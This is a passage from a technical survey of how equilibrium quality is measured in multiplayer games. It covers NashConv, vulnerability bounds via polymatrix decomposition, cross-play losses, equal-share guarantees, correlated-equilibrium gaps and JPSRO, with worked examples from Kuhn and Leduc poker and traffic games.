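A player can also lose chips by using a strategy from one Kuhn equilibrium against an opponent using a strategy from another. In some of the equilibria, player 3 bluffs with a 1 instead of a 2. Player 2 may then call occasionally with a 2, because the call catches those bluffs. Suppose player 2 calls with a 2 an eighth of the time after player 3 bets and player 1 folds, but player 3 uses the strategy from the table. Player 2 holds the only 2, so player 3 can't be bluffing and must have a 4. Every such call loses an extra chip. In Szafron and colleagues' example, these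 calls lose player 2 an average of 1/96 of a chip per hand, although both strategies come from exact equilibria.

Szafron and colleagues therefore recommend particular strategies within the family. Player 2 should bet equally often with a 1 and a 2 after player 1 checks, which rules out the losing calls, and player 3 should never bluff with a 1. These choices give each player the highest worst-case payoff if the others also use strategies from the family, but they do not protect against opponents who play some other way.

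### Approximate equilibria that are far from exact ones

Programs usually find approximate equilibria rather than exact ones. With three or more players this is often unavoidable, because every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities that a program can't write out in full. A NashConv of 0.0001 does not guarantee that an exact equilibrium with similar strategies exists.

Conversely, any profile close enough to an equilibrium has a small NashConv, because payoffs change smoothly with the players' probabilities. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) distinguishes between being "almost" at an equilibrium, where the deviation gains are small, and being "near" one, where the probabilities are similar. It measures distance by the largest difference in the probability of any pure strategy, so the distance is at most 1.

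Even in a game with one decision, a profile can leave little to gain from deviating and still be far from equilibrium. If a player can choose between payoffs of 1 and 1.001, always taking the smaller one leaves a gain of only 0.001, but the distance from equilibrium is 1. In this game, the gain must be well below 0.001, the difference between the payoffs, to guarantee that the profile is near equilibrium. With three or more players, the gain may have to be far smaller than any number in the payoff table.

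Etessami and Yannakakis construct a four-player game of this kind. They square 1/2 repeatedly, giving 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, until after m squarings they reach t = 1/2^(2^m). A game with several players can encode these multiplications because expected payoffs contain products of different opponents' probabilities. The first three players have only one equilibrium, in which player 1 uses two particular strategies with probabilities proportional to t and 2t. The fourth player guesses which of the two player 1 will use, and gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

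The fourth player should always guess the more likely strategy, so the whole game has exactly one equilibrium. But always guessing the other one lowers the fourth player's expected payoff by less than t. The guess does not affect anyone else's payoff, so NashConv is also below t. With ten squarings, it is below 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for double-precision arithmetic to store at full precision. Yet the fourth player's strategy is the opposite of its equilibrium strategy, at the maximum distance of 1. A similar construction with three players gives a distance of almost 1.

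Two-player games don't have such extreme cases. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that in these games, a program can guarantee any chosen distance from an equilibrium by making the largest gain small enough, and that the number of digits needed to write this gain grows only polynomially with the size of the game. In their games with three or four players, the number of digits can grow exponentially. For any particular game, a small enough gain still guarantees that an equilibrium is near, as they point out in the slides of an earlier talk, *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points* (2007). But a program can't determine from this fact alone how small the gain must be.

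Finding a profile near an exact equilibrium also appears to be harder than finding one where players gain little by deviating. The latter problem is in PPAD, the class discussed in the previous section. Etessami and Yannakakis show that, in games with three or more players, getting within any fixed distance below 1/2 of an equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether the square roots of given whole numbers add up to at most another given whole number. Since the 1970s, researchers have been unable to show that a "yes" answer to this problem always has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

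The size of the gains shows directly whether any player has a reason to switch strategies, and the slides mention an argument that this is enough for many uses in economics. But a small NashConv isn't a reliable way to predict what players will do at equilibrium. The four-player game was built to be extreme, so it doesn't show that approximate equilibria in poker are usually far from exact ones.

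### An equilibrium strategy in a tournament

Equilibrium strategies can still play well without these guarantees. Programs based on CFR had done well in three-player limit hold'em competitions, but this was weak evidence for equilibrium play because nobody knew whether the programs were close to an equilibrium, and their few opponents may have been poor. Ganzfried and colleagues removed the first uncertainty by entering an exact equilibrium strategy in a tournament of four-card, three-player Kuhn poker. They took the strategy from the family described above, following the recommendations for the best worst-case payoff within it.

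The opponents were ten agents that students had written for a class project, using neural networks, CFR, models of their opponents' behaviour and hand-written rules. Ganzfried and colleagues left out an eleventh, which was very slow and performed poorly. Every group of three agents played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, so each agent played 8.1 million hands. The organisers dealt the same cards in each seating order to reduce the effect of luck.

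The equilibrium agent finished first, winning about 281,000 chips in total. The next best agent won 254,000 and the worst lost 956,000. If these totals cover all the hands, the winner earned about 0.035 chips per hand and the runner-up about 0.031. Ganzfried and colleagues give no margins of error, though with so many hands luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The published totals add up to about −177,000 chips, but they should add up to zero if they cover the same matches, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

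They also tested a second strategy from the other end of the recommended range, in which player 2 bets more. The results were almost identical, so the choice between these two equilibria made little difference against these opponents, though such a choice can matter a great deal in principle.

Three copies of the equilibrium agent would break even on average if they rotated seats, so the agent won chips because its opponents departed from equilibrium. Two of the student agents accounted for about four-fifths of all the chips lost, so the ranking largely reflects how well each agent profited from a few weak players. The equilibrium agent did this better than the other agents, including those that tried to model their opponents, even though it didn't adapt to anyone. Ganzfried and colleagues present this as evidence that equilibrium strategies can succeed in multiplayer games, but add that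 the result may not carry over to other games.

The tournament is reasonable evidence about typical opponents, at least those that students are likely to write for a small poker game. It provides little evidence about the worst case, because the students had not built their agents to beat this particular strategy and no two agents were trained to work against it together. To find out how much the strategy could lose, we would need to measure its vulnerability by keeping it fixed while the other two players look for strategies that hurt it.

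## How much can an agent lose to opponents it did not train with?

Vulnerability measures how far a player's payoff can fall when the player keeps its strategy and the others change theirs. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define it as

vulnerability of i = uᵢ(profile) − min over others′ in S of [uᵢ(sᵢ, others′)]

where sᵢ is player i's strategy and S is a stated set of strategies for the other players. A deviation gain works the other way round: the others stay fixed and player i changes. The deviation gain is the player's incentive to change, while vulnerability is its exposure to changes by others.

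In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1's vulnerability to all possible opponents equals player 2's deviation gain. This equality can fail in other games, such as the coordination game. Two players who always choose a have no deviation gain, but each has a vulnerability of 1 because the other could switch to b. A player who tosses a coin to choose has a vulnerability of zero but earns only 0.5 on average, so low vulnerability doesn't imply a high payoff.

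Vulnerability also depends heavily on S. In the Kuhn poker equilibria of the previous section, player 1's vulnerability at β = 0 is 1/96 of a chip if the only change allowed is player 2's move to β = 1/4. It could be larger if players 2 and 3 may play anything. When S contains every strategy, the minimum is reached when the other players use the combination that hurts player i most, as a planned coalition would, even if it costs them money. Finding that combination is harder than finding a best response because the search covers several players' strategies at once.

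### A stable profile with an exposed player

MacQueen and Wright illustrate the difference with a three-player game, Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 takes β from it if it is relaxing and nothing if it is defending. If one attacker targets the other while the other targets player 0, the first takes β from the second. If the two attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

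The table shows what happens while player 0 relaxes.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 0's payoff | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | NashConv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 attacks player 0, player 2 attacks player 1 | −β | 0 | β | β |
| Both attack player 0 | −2β | β | β | 2β |

The profile in the top row is an exact equilibrium. Player 1 gains nothing by attacking player 0 alone, because it wins β from player 0 but loses β to player 2. Player 0 gains nothing by defending, because nobody is attacking it. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, it loses 2β, so its vulnerability is 2β even though the profile's NashConv is zero.

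Players 1 and 2 each gain β when both attack player 0, so they can have a reason to attack without spite. Once both are attacking, neither can gain by switching back, and only player 0 has a reason to change. If player 0 had been defending from the start, the profile would still have been an equilibrium with payoffs of zero for everyone, but player 0's vulnerability would have been zero. NashConv is zero at both equilibria, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

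### A bound from two-player games

Offense-Defense is a constant-sum polymatrix game, so it splits into separate two-player games. Player 1's effect on player 0 doesn't depend on what player 2 chooses, so the opponents can't hurt player 0 more by coordinating. Player 0's vulnerability is therefore the sum of what it can lose in each two-player game.

MacQueen and Wright use this to bound vulnerability. Suppose that in each two-player game, taken on its own, neither player could gain more than γ by switching. Since the payoffs in each game sum to a constant, no opponent can take more than γ from the agent. With n − 1 opponents, the agent's vulnerability is at most (n − 1)γ. In the top row of the table, players 1 and 2 could each gain β in their separate games against player 0. So γ is β and the bound is 2β, which is the amount player 0 can lose.

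The bound is useful for self-play only if it covers the strategies that training produces. Low-regret algorithms such as CFR lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, but afterwards the agent plays only its own marginal strategy, without the correlation. In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the marginal strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games with each opponent, and correlation between opponents does not affect the expected value of that sum. If γ holds at every Nash equilibrium of the game, the bound therefore applies to any strategy that such an algorithm converges to.

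Few real games are exactly polymatrix. For any other game, let δ be the largest difference between a player's payoff in that game and its payoff in a nearby constant-sum polymatrix game. Swapping one game for the other can change the agent's original payoff by δ and its worst-case payoff by another δ, so

vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The condition on γ is now stronger than before. The trained profile may be only an approximate equilibrium of the nearby game, with players able to gain up to 2nδ by deviating, so γ has to hold at all such profiles. With three players and a δ of 0.01, these are all the profiles in which no player can gain more than 0.06.

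Poker can be hard to approximate with a polymatrix game. Suppose player 1 bets in three-player Kuhn poker and both opponents hold higher cards. Player 1 wins 2 chips if both fold and loses 2 if at least one calls. In a polymatrix game, a call by player 2 would lower player 1's payoff by the same amount whatever player 3 did. Here the drop is 4 chips if player 3 folds and zero if player 3 calls. For these cards, even the closest sum of two-player payoffs is wrong by 1 chip. If δ were that large for the whole game, the 2δ term alone would be 2 chips, the most a player can lose in a hand, so the bound would be useless.

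The distance from a polymatrix game can also be too crude for other purposes. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, used it in 162 small random games to check whether revising part of one player's strategy was safe. By their standard, 143 of the revisions were harmless, but the check based on distance cleared only 2. A check based on the payoffs the players actually received cleared 104.

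MacQueen and Wright get a tighter bound by considering only strategies that self-play can produce. In their game Bad Card, a dealer gives one of three players a bad card. If that player stays in, it loses β when at least one opponent calls and wins β when both fold, so the game has the same problem as Kuhn poker. But folding a good card is a mistake that low-regret algorithms learn to avoid, and without those folds, Bad Card is exactly a constant-sum polymatrix game. The restriction applies to opponents too, so the bound doesn't cover an opponent who plays in ways that self-play would have eliminated.

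### Leduc poker and a toy version of Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright used three-player Leduc poker to test whether the restricted bound is small in practice. They ran CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, in self-play 900 times from slightly different random starting points, and divided the resulting profiles into 30 groups of 30. For each group, they used gradient descent to fit a constant-sum polymatrix game, aiming both to reproduce the real payoffs when strategies from the group played each other and to keep the gains from deviating in each two-player game small.

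On average, δ was about 0.009 and γ about 0.004, in a game where each player antes one chip. The largest values in any group were 0.021 for δ and 0.009 for γ. With three players the bound is 2γ + 2δ, so it averaged about 0.026. MacQueen and Wright also played the strategies in each group against one another and recorded the largest loss. The bound was between 1.89 and 3.05 times that loss, and 2.51 times on average, so the losses were around a hundredth of a chip per hand.

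The bound could hardly have failed here, because the experiment measured δ and γ on the same strategies that it then played against each other. The experiment does show that the numbers are small and the bound is reasonably tight, which is interesting because a sum of two-player payoffs fits some poker hands poorly.

The opponents, however, were all other CFR+ strategies, and they resembled each other. MacQueen and Wright measured the difference between profiles by comparing how often they reached each possible ending of the game, on a scale from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no endings in common. The two most different profiles in a group were typically only 0.22 apart. The group with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability. All the profiles were also close to equilibrium, with no deviation gain above 0.013. The experiment is therefore fairly good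 evidence of how a CFR+ agent fares against agents from other CFR+ runs. It is weak evidence about human opponents, and it doesn't address two opponents who have trained together to beat the agent.

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that the result extends to larger games. They suggest that self-play works in multiplayer Texas hold'em because good players, whether professionals or programs, stay in a part of the game that is close to a polymatrix game with low γ. They could not check this directly because no-limit Texas hold'em is too large for their method.

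They also tried a toy version of Hanabi, where they expected self-play to go wrong. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. In the toy version, chance deals one of two hands and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 sends one of two signals, and players 2 and 3 each guess the hand. Everyone earns 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise.

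Either signal can stand for either hand, so separate runs of CFR converged to opposite conventions. When an agent from one run played with partners from another, its payoff fell from about 1 to about 0. Its vulnerability was therefore about 1, the highest possible, although no player had any reason to harm another.

The bound was also about 1 for toy Hanabi. MacQueen and Wright's main text says that both δ and γ were much higher than in Leduc poker, but their appendix gives a δ of 0.5 and a γ of about zero. The fitted game gave every player a payoff of 0.5 at every ending, so nobody could gain by deviating. That makes γ zero and leaves all of the error in δ. A low γ is therefore reassuring only if δ is also low.

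### Agents from separate training runs

The Hanabi test, pairing agents that trained apart, works even when nobody can compute a worst case. Lanctot and colleagues used it on agents in small grid worlds, where each agent sees only part of its surroundings. They trained the same pair of learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. Their measure, joint-policy correlation, compares the average total reward of pairs that trained together with that of pairs that didn't:

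proportional loss = (average when trained together − average when trained apart) / average when trained together

In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. In gathering, the agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents earn a point when both reach their destinations. The rewards in the table are for agents that trained only with each other. The last column gives the loss when Lanctot and colleagues instead trained the agents with the parallel version of PSRO.

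| Environment | Total reward, trained together | Total reward, trained apart | Reported loss | Reported loss with PSRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

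(The figures for the middle map don't quite fit together. The published averages imply losses of 60.7% and 13.1% instead of 62.5% and 8.2%.)

Laser-tag agents lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their joint reward when paired with agents from a training run that differed only in its random seed. Agents in gathering and pathfind lost almost none, presumably because they could do well without coordinating. On the smallest laser-tag map, PSRO slightly lowered the reward of agents that had trained together, from 30.44 to 28.20, but raised the reward of agents that had not, from 20.03 to 26.63. On the largest map, the loss fell from 24.6% with three levels of training to 15.6% with five, but only to 15.0% with ten.

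Joint-policy correlation is a milder test than vulnerability because it averages over partners instead of picking the worst one. It also adds the two players' rewards, so one agent's heavy losses can be offset by the other's gains, and it covers only opponents from the same training procedure. A large loss is clear evidence that agents depend on their training partners, but a small loss is little evidence of how they would fare against someone trying to beat them.

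More recent tests against scripted opponents give mixed results. In *PillagerBench* (2025), the language-model agent TactiCrafter practised against a copy of itself in two Minecraft team games. In one game, its average score relative to the scripted opponents improved from −8 to −1.8 points after 15 episodes of self-play. In the other, where success depends more on what the opponent does, the score fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes. In a cyber-defence game from *PoolFlip* (2025), adding earlier versions of an agent to its training opponents made it worse against the scripted ones.

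By contrast, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play in the card game Big 2 did better against a scripted opponent than agents trained only against that opponent. A possible explanation is that the scripted opponent always led play into the same few situations, so agents trained only against it experienced too little of the game. Self-play can thus broaden or narrow an agent's experience, and it is hard to tell which without testing the agent against opponents it did not train with.

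### Opponents who stay close to what is expected

An agent can prepare for opponents who depart from expected play by a limited amount, which is a middle option between expecting familiar training partners and expecting the worst possible opponents. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player chooses the strategy that does best against the worst behaviour within a set distance of the others' equilibrium strategies. The distance reflects how much probability has to move between actions, and how far, to turn one strategy into another, so the behaviour considered can include actions that the others would never take in equilibrium. Setting the distance to zero gives a Nash equilibrium, while making it very large gives security strategies, which maximise each player's worst-case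 payoff against any opponent.

Their example is a self-driving vehicle approaching a family at the roadside. The vehicle can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. It is a Nash equilibrium for the vehicle to maintain its speed and the family to wait. If the family crosses anyway, the vehicle's payoff is −50 and the family's is −100, so even a one-in-ten chance of this contributes −5 to the vehicle's expected payoff. With security strategies, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so neither moves. The sensible outcome is for the vehicle to slow down and the family to wait. This is a strategically robust equilibrium for a suitable distance, but it is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a pair of security strategies.

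Lanzetti and colleagues prove that finding such an equilibrium is in PPAD, the same complexity class as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, the added robustness often raised every player's payoff. But the protection extends only to the distance someone chooses, so a player who prepared for a slightly careless pedestrian has no guarantee against a reckless one.

### Securing an equal share

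All of these measures start from what an agent earned, or expected to earn, with familiar opponents. An agent that did badly in training may therefore score well because it has little to lose. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed standard instead. It considers symmetric games, in which every player has the same actions and the payoffs don't depend on who sits where. Poker and Mahjong fit this description if seats are assigned randomly. If the payoffs add up to C among n players, an agent secures an equal share when it earns at least C/n on average. In a zero-sum game, this means at least breaking even on average.

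Any equilibrium strategy secures an equal share in a two-player symmetric zero-sum game, but it may not with three players. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three agree, they earn nothing. Otherwise the two in the majority earn 1/2 each and the one in the minority loses 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. An agent that learned to choose 0 loses 1 per round if its opponents both choose 1. Training only against copies of itself can't solve this, because the agent gets no information about which option its opponents prefer.

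Ge and colleagues show that an agent can secure an equal share if all its opponents use the same strategy and that strategy changes slowly enough for the agent to learn it. If every opponent plays y and the agent copies y, then by symmetry all the players earn the same on average. The agent's best response to y does at least as well.

Both conditions are necessary. In a majority vote with reversed payoffs, the player in the minority wins 1 and the other two lose 1/2 each. If the opponents never adapt but use different strategies, one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1, the agent matches one of them whatever it does and loses 1/2 every round.

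Even if both opponents must use the same strategy, they can exploit any fixed strategy in the original majority vote, provided they can respond to the agent's probabilities. They choose whichever option the agent is less likely to pick. The agent does best by tossing a coin, and it still loses 1/2 per round on average.

Copying is much more powerful with two players. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) proves that in two-player symmetric games, a copying strategy can make the players' average payoffs nearly equal over many games, whatever the opponent does. In a general-sum game, those payoffs may be equally bad. With three players, copying one opponent gives no protection against the other. In the reversed majority vote, a player who copies one opponent shares the loss with that opponent.

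The requirement that all opponents play alike is a reasonable approximation when opponents are drawn at random from a large population. Suppose a website randomly seats N people at tables of n. Ge and colleagues prove that facing n − 1 random people is nearly the same, on average, as facing n − 1 copies of the population's average strategy. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N, which is 0.0032 for six-player tables drawn from 10,000 people. A large population is also unlikely to change its habits because of one newcomer. The argument depends on random seating, so it fails if friends arrange to sit together.

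How the agent should learn depends on how fast the opponents change. If they never change, Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that have earned more, falls short of an equal share by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. If the opponents change at a moderate pace, it may be better to copy what one of them did in the previous round. If the agent's possible payoffs change from round to round by a total of V over T rounds, copying loses at most (V + 1)/T per round on average, or about 0.01 if V is 100 and T is 10,000. An algorithm that tries to beat the opponents can win more, but its error grows with the cube root of V/T, which is much larger than V/T when V/T is small.

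Ge and colleagues tested self-play under easy conditions. In their majority-vote game, the opponents never changed strategy and chose one option 51% of the time. The best response is to always choose that option, which earns about 0.01 per round. Hedge, playing against the opponents' actual strategy, learned to do this in all 100 runs. Several versions of self-play, including some that started from a perfect imitation of the opponents, settled on the wrong option in 42% to 52% of runs and lost about 0.01 per round. In a second game with 30 players, self-play lost 12.67 per round while Hedge won 1.00. Ge and colleagues designed this game so that self-play would tend toward an equilibrium that does badly against the chosen opponents, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

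Hedge secured its share only against the opponents it had learned about. In the majority vote, its strategy was as exploitable as those from self-play, because it would lose 1 per round if both opponents switched to the other option.

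## What do correlated-equilibrium gaps measure?

NashConv applies when each player randomises separately, but players can often do better by coordinating their random choices. A traffic light, for example, coordinates two drivers at a crossroads: they can't predict which of them will get a green light, but they know that they won't both get one. Correlated-equilibrium gaps measure how much players could gain by disobeying such a signal.

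*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a traffic-light game. Two drivers arrive at a junction, and each chooses to go or wait. Driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 1 goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Driver 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

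The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11. This equilibrium treats the drivers equally, but both wait at the same time in about 83% of meetings, they crash in one meeting out of 121, and each earns nothing on average.

If a traffic light picks one driver at random to go and has the other wait, each driver's expected payoff is 0.5 and they never crash. The drivers can't achieve this by randomising independently, because if each sometimes goes, they will sometimes both go.

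### Where the correlation comes from

Game theorists usually describe the signal as coming from a mediator, a trusted third party who draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player its recommended action. A player's recommendation may reveal something about the others' recommendations. For instance, a driver with a green light knows that the other light is red. A random seed shared by the players can serve as the mediator. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use one in *Õ(T^{-1}) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* and call it a "virtual coordinator".

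Correlation can also come from a shared history. Suppose the two drivers meet every day and take turns. After 100 days, each has gone 50 times while the other waited. Picking a day at random from this record gives the same distribution as the traffic light, although the drivers coordinated by the date instead of a signal. Learning algorithms such as CFR produce correlation similarly, though less deliberately, because the players' strategies change together during training.

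### Two equilibrium conditions

Let D(a, b) be the probability that player i is told to play a while the others are told to play b. D is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if, for every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

sum over b of D(a, b) × [uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b)] ≤ 0

In other words, a player who has seen its recommendation can't gain by doing something else, as long as the others obey theirs.

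A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) requires less. The player must decide whether to take part before seeing its recommendation, and if it declines, it has to commit to one fixed action. The condition is that, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

sum over a and b of D(a, b) × [uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b)] ≤ 0

Adding the CE inequalities over all recommended actions gives the CCE inequality, so every CE is a CCE. A Nash equilibrium is a CE in which the players' actions are independent.

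Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the two conditions can differ. Suppose a mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends the same move to both players. They always tie, so each earns zero. A player who commits to a fixed move in advance also earns zero on average, because the opponent is equally likely to play each of the three moves. The distribution is therefore a CCE. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will play rock too, and can win every time by playing paper, so the distribution is a very poor approximation of a CE. A CCE is thus a plausible prediction only if players can't act on their recommendations or have committed before seeing them.

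### From conditions to gaps

The CE gap measures the total gain available from disobedience. For each recommended action, find the replacement that would help the player most, and weight the gain by how often the mediator makes that recommendation:

CE gain of i = sum over a of ( max over a′ of [sum over b of D(a, b) × (uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b))] )

Keeping the recommended action is one of the options, so this can't be negative. For the CCE gap, the player gets only one replacement, which it uses whatever the recommendation:

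raw CCE gain of i = max over a′ of [sum over a and b of D(a, b) × (uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b))]

In the rock-paper-scissors example, each player's CE gain is 1 and its CCE gain is 0.

The raw CCE gain can be negative because a player who commits to a fixed action gives up the benefit of the signal. In the traffic-light example, obeying yields 0.5, always waiting yields 0, and always going yields −4.5. The best fixed action, waiting, therefore has a raw gain of −0.5. Marris and colleagues replace negative gains with zero before summing across players.

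The order matters because otherwise one player's loss from ignoring the signal could offset another player's gain. Suppose a faulty light lets driver 1 go alone 90% of the time and driver 2 go alone 6% of the time, and shows both drivers green the other 4%. Driver 1 earns 0.5 on average by obeying and would lose that by always waiting. Driver 2 earns −0.34 on average and would gain 0.34 by always waiting. The raw gains add up to −0.16, which would look like an equilibrium, but the CCE gap is 0.34.

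As with NashConv, papers differ in how they combine the players' gains. Marris and colleagues add them up, as does *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024). *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest gain of any player for the CE gap, and *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the CCE gap. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the CE gap is 2 as a sum and 1 as a maximum.

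If the players randomise independently and the gains are summed over the players, the CE gap and the CCE gap both equal NashConv. A recommendation then reveals nothing about the other players' actions, so the same replacement is best for every recommendation. A player who can choose a separate replacement for each recommendation therefore gains no more than one who commits to a single action in advance, and both gains equal the ordinary deviation gain.

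A low gap therefore describes the joint distribution and not the strategies that make it up. A player's marginal strategy is its own part of the distribution, played without the correlation. With the traffic light, each driver's marginal strategy is to go half the time. Suppose the light breaks and both drivers go on doing this independently:

| | Light working | Light broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
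| Probability of a crash | 0 | 1/4 |
| Each driver's average payoff | 0.5 | −2.25 |
| Payoff from always waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff from always going | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Raw gain from the best fixed action | −0.5 | 2.25 |
| CE gap and CCE gap (summed) | 0 | 4.5 |

With the light broken, the drivers act independently, so NashConv is also 4.5. Each driver goes as often as before, but the profile has changed from an exact equilibrium to one far from any equilibrium.

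### Solving for an equilibrium directly

CE and CCE are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities D(a, b), so a linear program can find a distribution that satisfies them. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the Nash problem, which is PPAD-complete even for two players. Nash equilibria are harder to compute because the players must act independently, which introduces products of their probabilities.

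Because the conditions are linear, any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which is not true of Nash equilibria. The traffic light, for example, is an equal mixture of the two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops. Linearity also means that a linear program can find the CE with the highest total payoff. This total is at least as high as in the best Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is a CE.

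The linear program has few conditions (900 for a CE with ten players and ten actions each, or 100 for a CCE), but it needs a probability for every cell of the payoff table, so it is impractical for games with many players.

### Learning with low regret

Players can also reach these equilibria through repeated play, without anyone writing out the whole game. A player's external regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action every time:

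regret of i = max over a′ of [sum over rounds t of uᵢ(a′, others in round t)] − [sum over rounds t of uᵢ(round t)]

Now take the average joint play, which means picking one of the T rounds at random and having every player use its strategy from that round. Dividing the regret by T gives exactly the raw CCE gain of this distribution:

regret of i / T = raw CCE gain of i under the average joint play

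For example, the drivers who take turns have each earned 50 after 100 days. Always waiting would have earned 0, and always going would have earned 50 − 500 = −450. Each driver's regret is therefore −50, or −0.5 per day, which is the raw gain calculated for the traffic light.

An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret falls to zero or below. If every player uses such an algorithm, the CCE gap of their average joint play goes to zero in any finite game, with any number of players. The CE gap is related to swap regret in the same way that the CCE gap is related to external regret. Swap regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by replacing each action with the best substitute for it (for example, paper whenever it played rock, and scissors whenever it played paper).

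Mao and colleagues use a standard construction that turns algorithms with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs a separate learner for each of its actions. For example, the learner for rock works out what the player should have done when it played rock. In each round, every learner outputs probabilities over the actions, and the player chooses its own probabilities so that they stay the same when each action's share is redistributed according to that action's learner. Each learner then receives the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability of its action. If none of the learners has much external regret, no rule for replacing each action with another would have helped the player much.

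When a one-shot game is repeated T times, standard algorithms keep regret to the order of √T even against hostile opponents. The gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. It shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/T, if all the players use suitable "optimistic" algorithms, which treat the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. This is because opponents who are also learning gradually are easier to predict than hostile ones.

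Markov games, which move through a series of states, are harder. Cai and colleagues cite earlier proofs that low regret is generally unattainable in these games against arbitrary opponents, and that under standard assumptions no fast algorithm achieves it even when all the players run that algorithm. In their method and that of Mao and colleagues, the players therefore minimise a form of regret separately at each state, and the results are combined into a joint policy whose gap shrinks at nearly the same 1/T rate. To carry out this policy, the players use shared random numbers at each step to choose an iteration from the training history, and all play their strategies from that iteration. The training history thus serves as the mediator, provided all players have the same random numbers.

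Learning algorithms can also avoid the large table of joint actions. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate CCE when players want protection against errors in their model of the environment. The number of samples it needs depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, and grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

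### Joint policy-space response oracles

Marris and colleagues used these ideas to extend policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains best responses to mixtures of the policies in the other players' pools. In PSRO, each player has a separate mixture. Their extension, joint PSRO (JPSRO), uses a single distribution over combinations of the players' policies, so the players' choices of policy can be correlated.

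Each iteration first computes the payoffs for every combination of policies in the pools. A procedure called a meta-solver then chooses a CE or CCE of this smaller game. In the CCE version, each player trains one best response to the others' part of the distribution and adds it to its pool. In the CE version, a player trains a separate best response for each policy the distribution might recommend, against the others' policies as distributed given that recommendation. The process stops when no best response earns more than following the distribution.

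JPSRO's distribution is always an equilibrium among the policies in the pools, so a player can gain only by using a policy that isn't there yet. Once the pools contain all the best responses, nobody can gain, and the distribution is an equilibrium of the whole game. JPSRO must eventually converge because a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies to add. This could take exponentially long in the worst case, though Marris and colleagues found it much faster in practice. In the CE version, the pools can also roughly double in size at each iteration, so Marris and colleagues limited this growth in their experiments by adding only the best response with the largest gain for each player.

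JPSRO was tested on three small games, with exact best responses and a limit of six hours per run. In three-player Kuhn poker, several meta-solvers reduced the CCE gap to zero within numerical accuracy. A zero CCE gap is a much easier target than the near-zero NashConv that other researchers have sought in the same game.

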